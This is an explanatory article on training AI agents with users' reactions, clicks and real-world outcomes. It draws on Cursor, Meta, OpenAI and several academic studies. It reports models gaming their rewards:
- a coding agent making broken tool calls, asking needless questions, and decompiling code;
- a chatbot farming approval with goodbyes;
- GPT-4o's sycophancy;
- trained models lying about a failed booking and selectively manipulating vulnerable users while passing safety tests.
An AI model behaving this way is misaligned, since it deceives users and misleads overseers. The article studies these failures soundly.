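Both methods still need an existing environment with tasks in it. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* also needs the expert recordings. ECHO's training set combined 2,700 curated tasks with 6,170 generated ones, and the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once in 16 attempts.

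### New information, or old information rearranged?

A program's output follows from its text and its input, so the model in *Absolute Zero* could in principle have worked out every answer without the interpreter. It often got them wrong, and learning to get them right made it more capable, as AlphaGo Zero became stronger by exploring the consequences of rules it already had. But the exercises couldn't teach it facts about the world missing from both its weights and the rules of Python. The gains fit this account, since they grew with the size of the coding model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion, and were smaller for the weaker Llama model. A better test would be whether the trained model can solve problems that the original never solves in thousands of attempts.

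Generated worlds can also pass information from one model to another. In *Agent World Model*, GPT-5 wrote the worlds and judged the attempts, while the agents trained in them had at most 14 billion parameters. The agents may have improved partly by picking up GPT-5's knowledge of how shops and calendars work, through practice instead of demonstrations. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, as Zhao and colleagues point out about imitation. It would need to know whether a model improves by practising in worlds it wrote itself, which the transfer experiments did not test.

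A generated world can contain rules that the agent doesn't know. Eight of the 36 worlds in *AutoEnv* reverse ordinary meanings, so that poison might restore health and water might reduce it. An agent has to experiment to do well in these worlds, which is useful practice in learning, but the rules it learns don't hold outside them.

Learning from replies is the most likely to add information, if the replies come from real software. A sandboxed terminal runs the same programs as an office terminal, and its error messages can correct the agent's wrong predictions about how those programs behave. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation supports this, although WebShop is a simulation, so some of what the agent learned there may be true only of WebShop. If a model writes the replies instead, an agent trained to predict them learns the model's errors along with what it gets right.

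Even real software contains only part of what an agent needs to know. With a terminal and a copy of the export program, an agent could invent a customer named O'Brien and discover the crash without a bug report. But it could not find out from the terminal how many customers type a curly apostrophe, or whether they wanted a different file format.

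## Can the behaviour of real users replace hired judges?

A customer who exports a list every Monday knows which file format she needs, and her behaviour can reveal it without anyone paying her to judge an agent. Companies that run AI products already record a lot of this behaviour. To train on it, they need a loop with six steps:

1. Serve the current version of the model to users.
2. Log what users do after each of its actions.
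3. Convert the log into rewards, such as +1 if a user keeps a patch and −1 if she undoes it.
4. Update the model's weights.
5. Test the updated model.
6. Release it and start again.

Users replace the hired judges, and their own work supplies the tasks. But someone at the company still decides, in the third step, what counts as a good reaction. The company also can't return a customer to the same starting point, so it has to average over many users with different problems instead of comparing several attempts at the same one.

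Users, too, sometimes judge an output before seeing its consequences. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code has usually not run it yet. If the line is still there a week later, that is better evidence that it works.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code on the screen doesn't contain enough information for any model to guess what comes next, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

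Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when *p* is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at 40% and −0.15 at 10%. For any other threshold *t*, the rewards would be 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. With a threshold of 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor has to choose this ratio itself, because users' key presses can't determine whether it is right. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

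Rejections must be inferred from the log. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spent twelve seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it, it would be recorded as a rejection.

Each update needs data from the model being updated, so Cursor has to release every new version to users before the next update. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

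The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The benefit was fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was designed to achieve. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Cursor, which sells the product, doesn't report whether programmers also finished their work sooner or wrote better code.

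### A new Composer every five hours

Tab's reward follows a single suggestion. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so users' reactions are harder to interpret. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the loop to this agent.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs the new version through its test suites, and releases it if it finds no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. The reward is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress.

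Cursor ran an A/B test of the result on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing what happened. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, error ranges or starting rates, so it's unclear how far chance could explain the two smaller changes. Edit survival is also close to the training reward, which was partly based on the agent's edits, and a bad edit may survive because nobody has looked at it.

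Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that appeared during this training. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer avoided a negative reward.

To see why this worked, suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the agent solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, whereas a discarded one has no effect. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less probable and the alternatives, including broken commands, more probable, even if it never rewards a broken command. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken commands in the data as negative examples. Golubev and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they discarded overlong attempts.

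In the second hack, Composer asked unnecessary clarifying questions. Since the reward depended partly on its edits, the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question and writing no code. Tab relies on the same incentive. An agent that earns zero for doing nothing will do nothing whenever it expects acting to earn less. This is useful in a tool that interrupts people, but not in one they have asked to fix a bug. Cursor noticed during monitoring that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the new formula.

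They accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because any stage from the logging to the reward formula may contain a fault, but they argue that the cheating is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want to finish their work and will object. The developers can then learn from each hack what to repair.

The two examples support this only in part. Real users were present in both cases, and the reward still favoured the hack. Cursor discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring the edit rate. The same kind of monitoring works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes training tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature removed from a codebase. In one case, the agent decoded a leftover cache file to recover the description of a deleted function. In another,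 it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools, without any users.

Real users help catch faults that they can see and that annoy them, such as a pointless question from the agent, but they help much less with hidden faults. For example, a patch that silently leaves customers out of an export could stay in the codebase for months and earn a good reward the whole time.

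### Hearts for a chatbot

Meta's chatbot gives a clearer example, because its developers published what the model gained and lost. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained it on heart reactions, which users add by pressing and holding a reply. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more closely associated with users returning. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may not be causal, since people who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

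Hearts are too rare to use directly as rewards for individual replies, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict them. They trained it on a million logged replies, raising the share with hearts to 10% to give it enough positive examples. They then used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in live tests in how often users gave hearts.

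This result is good evidence that the model can help choose which version to release. It is weaker evidence that the model can safely serve as a reward, because none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so they had not drifted towards replies that the model overrates.

In the next experiment, Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with three reward models. Two, for helpfulness and safety, were trained on the preferences of hired annotators and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third predicted hearts, and its weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version of the chatbot. Meta then tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

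| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yielded about 1,000 hearts at baseline, 1,097 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher one. The reported 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%, so that gain could be close to zero, while the larger gain is much more certain.

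The paper's introduction presents the 28% increase as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% in its own measurements. Part of the drop could reflect a difference in taste, since Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. But the researchers also found that the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

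The version with the higher weight also began to use phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and to end conversations unnecessarily. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, although the goodbye itself doesn't make users satisfied. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

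The version with the most visible hack also received the most hearts from live users, which counts against Cursor's argument that live users expose hacks. The researchers recognized the problem by reading that version's replies. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where rewarding approval could also encourage flattery and manipulation.

Han and colleagues limited the hack by lowering the weight on hearts. For future work, they suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would let a low score from the hired annotators' reward model override the users' reactions.

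### Clicks on advertisements

Advertising provides a much more frequent signal than hearts, because each time someone sees an advertisement, they either click on it or don't. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) used clicks to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests alternative wordings for an advertiser's text.

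Advertisers on Facebook had often tested several texts with everything else unchanged. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. They did not compare unrelated advertisements, because differences in product, picture and audience also affect clicks. Their method is close to the comparison within a group that GRPO makes in a sandbox.

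They then trained a reward model on the pairs, using a standard formula for preferences. If texts A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted chance that A is the preferred text is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If texts A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A beats B is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. A simpler model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. During reinforcement learning, AdLlama was trained to maximise the score minus two penalties, one for moving too far from the original model and one for length. The length penalty was needed because the model otherwise tended to write long advertisements.

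Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 text variations. The test compared AdLlama with a model trained to imitate example advertisements written by contractors and a larger language model. Advertisers given AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, equivalent to a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this increase. These advertisers also created 18.5% more text variations but not more advertisements, which suggests that they liked AdLlama's suggestions better.

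The test shows that training on clicks can improve a model previously trained only to imitate examples. It doesn't show that this works better than training on hired judges' ratings, because no version of the model was trained on such ratings. All the researchers were current or former employees of Meta, which sells the advertising.

Another problem is that most advertisers want sales rather than clicks. Suppose 100,000 people see each of two texts. The first gets 3,300 clicks and 2% of those people buy, which makes 66 sales. The second describes the product more accurately. It gets 3,100 clicks, but 3% of those people buy, which makes 93 sales. Training on clicks would favour the first text. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are so rare that they make a much noisier reward. Clicks also don't measure whether the text is creative or follows the advertiser's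 instructions about tone. Advertisers provide some protection, since they must select a text before the public sees it.

A later outcome can help check what clicks mean. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a live test, from 7 April to 8 May 2026, of a language model that reorders property listings. Clicks rose by 5.3%, and users also scheduled more property visits. Scheduling a visit takes more commitment than clicking on a photograph, so the improvement probably didn't come only from more tempting listings. The test used users' behaviour to evaluate the system, not to reward it during training.

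*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to a recommendation service and learns from the results of live tests. It stores each change and its result in a tree of past experiments, which it consults before proposing the next change. Human experts can block a proposal that endangers the system, but they don't alter proposals or judge their benefit, which the live test measures. This division of work is sensible, because a live test can reveal a danger only by exposing users to it.

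### Complaints as training data

A comment such as "add some statistics" gives much more information than a heart or a click because it explains what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University studied such comments in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model classified 26.5% of users' messages as retries that included feedback, but only 1.25% as praise. The researchers tried two ways of training on these conversations.

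In the first method, the model uses the user's comment to rewrite its unsatisfactory reply, and training makes the rewrite more probable than the original. The second method also works for requests without feedback. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model ranks them using a short description of the user's preferences, drawn from that person's earlier conversations. Training then raises the probability of the best reply relative to the worst.

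Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used OpenAI's o3 as the judge. Before training, o3 preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites guided by users' comments raised this to 52.0%. Training on new replies, which the model wrote without seeing the user's comment or its own first attempt, raised it to 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points could be gained without the comments. In a smaller check, ten people preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama model 72.6% of the time.

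The comments were also unreliable. Some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests, so the researchers used reward models as judges to discard poor corrections. Without this filter, the improvement was only 2.5 points.

None of this took place in a live product. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training data with Llama's, so a user's complaint may not fit the reply that now comes before it. They had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated users who made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", using step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected to locate the errors. The average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8, but the feedback behind this gain came from hired labellers.

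AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), a summary of a talk by Ronak Malde, describes another method, which uses a comment as a hint. Malde is the founder of Trajectory, a start-up that sells training on data from deployed products. The model computes the token probabilities for its attempt twice, once with the original instructions and once with the hint added to them. Training then moves the first set of probabilities towards the second. This needs only one attempt at each task, so the company doesn't have to reproduce the user's situation. It also gives guidance on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt.

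But a hint can reveal too much. If a user can't log in and the hint names the expired credential, the model may learn to guess the cause without investigating. To prevent this, Malde has a language model rewrite the hint so that it only recommends checking the logs. Training also became unstable on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls, and the model kept reconsidering its decisions. Malde reported that, with corrections for these problems, a 120-billion-parameter model trained with hints did better on long office tasks than with reinforcement learning, but he gave no scores. He said that his company still updates models in offline batches and is far from having them learn in real time.

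### What the companies kept

Cursor continued to build simulated environments while it was training on its users' behaviour. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in imitations of real Cursor sessions. The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor's Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the imitations have to be close because the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment.

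Cursor also tests new versions on real work. CursorBench, one of the suites they must pass before release, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions. Its typical instruction is shorter than those in public benchmarks (390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055), and its typical solution is larger (181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10). In one task, the agent gets a short complaint that a program reports failure after succeeding, and has to find the cause from the code and misleading logs. People's everyday work can make an authored test more realistic even when their reactions aren't used as the reward.

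| System | What users supplied | What the developers kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | A chosen threshold for showing a suggestion |
| Cursor Composer | Reactions to edits and replies | Simulated training, test suites and monitoring |
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | Helpfulness and safety models trained on hired annotators' preferences |
| AdLlama | Clicks | Initial training on written examples, and approval by advertisers |
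| Jin and colleagues' model | Requests and comments | Reward models to filter and rank replies |

Employees of Cursor and Meta produced the live results for the first four systems, and outside researchers can't easily repeat a test on either company's users. None of these tests compared users' behaviour alone with hired judges alone. Han and colleagues came closest, since their baseline used only the annotators' reward models, but they didn't train a version on hearts alone. Their results show the effect of adding users' reactions to hired judgement, but not whether a company could do without the judges. The fall in helpfulness is a reason to expect problems if a company relied on users' reactions alone.

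Tab and AdLlama also have unusually favourable conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that companies more often deploy reinforcement learning where a system makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and gets frequent feedback, and that they usually confine it to a narrow part of a larger system. It also found that many papers that describe their results as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. Composer is a more ambitious case because it chooses its own sequence of commands, but its users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work alone for longer to get feedback less often, although each reaction will then concern a finished piece of work.

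## What goes wrong when users' approval is the reward?

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, and Cursor's coding agent learned to ask needless questions. Anyone who read the output could see both faults. But approval can also reward an agent for misleading people about what it has done for them, and then their ratings no longer reveal the fault.

### A television without 8K

A user's approval at the end of a conversation can differ from what she would think if she knew the consequences, and both can differ from what benefits her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied these gaps in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop where a chatbot can see every product's specifications but the customer has to ask about them.

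Suppose she wants a television with 8K resolution. The shop sells a 4K set for $1,000 and two 8K sets, for $1,400 and $1,800. Liang and colleagues score her benefit as −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs, and 0 if she buys nothing. If the product has the feature,

benefit = lowest price of any product with the feature / price she paid.

The benefits in this table follow their formula, while the ratings, out of 5, are only illustrative.

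| Chatbot's advice | Rating after the chat | Rating after a month of use | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the $1,000 set has 8K | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Recommends the $1,800 set and hides the $1,400 one | 4 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Recommends the $1,400 set | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The false claim gets the best rating after the chat because it promises her the feature at the lowest price. Her later rating falls only if she discovers the truth. If she watches only ordinary broadcasts, she may never notice, and her rating could stay at 5 while her benefit is −1. In the second row, she is satisfied because she doesn't know she overpaid by $400. The formula is also a proxy, because it doesn't account for the possibility that, even with full knowledge, she might love a television she can't afford.

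### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

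OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that OpenAI combines several rewards, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

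Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. In some cases memory also made sycophancy worse, although the company has no evidence that it does so generally.

Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one. Suppose the primary reward is 0.7 for an honest reply and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' ratings is 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.66 to 0.58. If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.62, even though the individual scores are the same. OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual weights or report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't check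 the company's assessment of the role the thumbs ratings played.

The update had passed most of its tests. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests track measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on these. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the new reward.

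Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers, who were hired to judge the model and had no personal stake in its answers, came closer to spotting the problem than the users did.

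In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results looked good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

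OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to reward agreement, and later experiments mostly support this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% higher on having been right and 10% lower on willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

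In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared two extremes. They instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, so participants may have disliked the criticism as much as they liked the praise. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% that random choice would produce. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they chose gave the most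 useful advice.

People trust some kinds of flattery more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates obsequiousness, uncritical agreement and excitement. Across two studies, participants trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more when they found it excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust.

These results fit with those of Cheng and colleagues if flattery earns trust mainly when people don't recognize it. Participants in the Cheng experiments often called the endorsing model "objective" or "fair". If that explanation is right, training on approval would discourage obvious fawning but favour subtler flattery that users mistake for an independent opinion.

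Cheng and colleagues also suspect that training for immediate satisfaction has already pushed models towards appeasing users. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared flattery and agreement in models from different periods and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy. This counts against the idea that competition for users inevitably makes each generation of models more flattering. It doesn't show that approval is a safe reward, because developers may have been training against sycophancy at the same time.

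### Manipulating 2% of users

A model that can tell users apart can flatter only some of them. In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on the approval of simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each round of training, the updated model talked to more users.

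In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In other settings, it agreed with extreme political opinions and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering.

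The researchers then tested a therapy-like setting where only some users would reward harmful advice. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others' implied that they made their own decisions. Even when just 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage their harmful impulses while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

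Suppose 2% of conversations are with manipulable users, who approve only of encouragement, and all other users approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval in 98% of conversations, while one that gives everyone encouragement earns it in 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can reach 100% by giving each group what it approves of. It can gain the last two percentage points only through manipulation, and a developer who looked at average approval would see a small improvement.

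Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They added examples from safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. When 2% of users were manipulable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

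The researchers gave the simulated users their weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. They acknowledge the feedback was unrealistic in the setting about harmful choices, because simulated users who made the harmful choice had a good experience. The experiment does show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find a small group of exploitable users if one exists.

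Later studies with real people support parts of this result. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people with many different backgrounds and personalities, so the harm need not be confined to a vulnerable few. Liang and colleagues again found that training on immediate approval led a chatbot to deceive simulated customers, then tested such a chatbot's advice on human participants. Neither study tested whether a model trained on real users' feedback would single out a vulnerable minority. OpenAI's remark about memory is relevant here because a chatbot that remembers a user has more information to distinguish her from others.

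### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the ratings but moves them to a later point. When a customer rates a chatbot before her television arrives, she is predicting how satisfied she will be, and the prediction depends on what the chatbot told her. Suppose its false claim makes her 95% sure that the $1,000 set has 8K. If she values a set with 8K at +1 and one without it at −1, her expected value is

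0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

If the chatbot had said it didn't know, she might have been 50% sure, for an expected value of 0. The lie raises her expected value to 0.90 without changing the television, so training on her immediate rating favours the lie.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer first decides what to buy. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, then simulates what happens next, such as the arrival of a television without 8K. An evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot, which is then trained on the ratings as usual. A false claim that the television has 8K can still persuade the customer to buy it, but it leads to a bad rating because it can't change the simulated resolution.

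The evaluator can see only part of the future, and Liang and colleagues calculate how much this matters. If the evaluator sees *N* steps, and γ is the discount factor, what happens afterwards can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for an immediate rating, 3.1 for a rating after 10 steps and 0.38 for one after 30. A longer wait therefore reduces how much later surprises can matter, but it doesn't help when the evaluator sees a fault and fails to recognize it.

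During the main training, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people, supplied the ratings, and it also simulated the outcomes. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average benefit was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes less accurately.

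Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. The participants chose questions, read replies the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They gave one rating immediately and another after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
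|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test that used only those ratings would have missed the difference. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, although the purchases were imaginary and a missing feature is easy to recognize.

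RLHS falls between relying on human judgement and relying on real-world outcomes. Someone still rates the result, so the reward can reflect preferences that no sensor records, but the rating comes after the consequences. If a customer rates a real television after using it, her rating is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. When the outcome is simulated, the world model's forecast replaces the customer's. The chatbot's words can't distort that forecast, but it can still be wrong. If every simulated television works perfectly, the chatbot won't learn to warn customers about an unreliable brand. Predicting whether advice will save a friendship is much harder than checking a television's resolution, and Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations.

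Participants in the experiment who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating. A chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could therefore avoid a low hindsight rating, much as the booking chatbot avoided blame by discouraging the trip.

### Which reactions are harder to manipulate?

Thumbs, hearts and ratings at the end of a chat are the most easily distorted, because users often give them when most of what they know about the result comes from the agent. Collecting ratings later helps only if users have learned more about the result by then. Return visits cover a longer period, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that endorsed them. If OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction mainly by whether people came back, it could reward the same flattery again.

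An agent has less influence over a user's reaction when that reaction follows evidence the agent doesn't control. A customer who returns a television has seen the picture, a traveller who complains about a missing ticket has heard from the airline, and a programmer who removes an edit after a customer's export crashes is responding to the software. These reactions also take some effort, so a pleasant tone alone is unlikely to prevent them.

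The absence of a complaint is much weaker evidence, partly because people who never bought a television can't return one. Suppose one shopping assistant sells televisions to 80 of 100 customers, and 8 return them. Another discourages most of its 100 customers and sells to only 30, of whom 2 return them. The second has a lower return rate (6.7% compared with 10%), but only 28 of its customers keep a television they wanted, while 72 of the first assistant's do. Rewarding the number of televisions customers keep would correct this, but it would also encourage the assistant to pressure people who didn't need one.

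Users' later reactions are least reliable as a reward when users depend on the agent to interpret what happened. If a chatbot has convinced a user that he was right in a quarrel with a friend, he may take the friend's silence as further proof and rate the advice even higher.

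## Can events and physical results supply the reward with nobody judging?

An agent's forecast of tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas can be scored against a weather station's reading, without a user's rating, and nothing the agent writes can change that reading. Several research teams have therefore used forecasting to test whether events alone can train an agent.

### A reward that makes honesty pay

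Suppose the question is whether the temperature will be between 84 and 85°F. The agent reports a probability *p*. Once the day is over, *z* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and

reward = −(*p* − *z*)².

This reward is the negative of the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in a weather journal in 1950. It is 0 for a forecast that was certain and right, and −1 for one that was certain and wrong.

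If the true chance is 0.6, an agent that reports 0.6 earns −0.16 when the event happens and −0.36 when it doesn't. Its average is

0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24.

An agent that reports 0.9 earns −0.01 or −0.81, for an average of −0.33. More generally, if the true chance is *q*, then

average reward = −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*).

The agent can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the agent does best by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

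Some reasonable-looking formulas don't reward honest forecasts. If the reward were −|*p* − *z*|, the negative of the distance between forecast and outcome, an agent forecasting an event with probability 0.6 would average −0.48 by reporting 0.6 and −0.40 by reporting 1, so it would learn to exaggerate. Even when an event supplies the outcome, a person still has to choose a formula that rewards honesty.

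*Future-as-Label* (2026) uses another proper rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. The log score has no lower limit, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier reward does. If an agent gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the log score is −4.6, while the Brier reward is −0.98.

### Practising on settled questions

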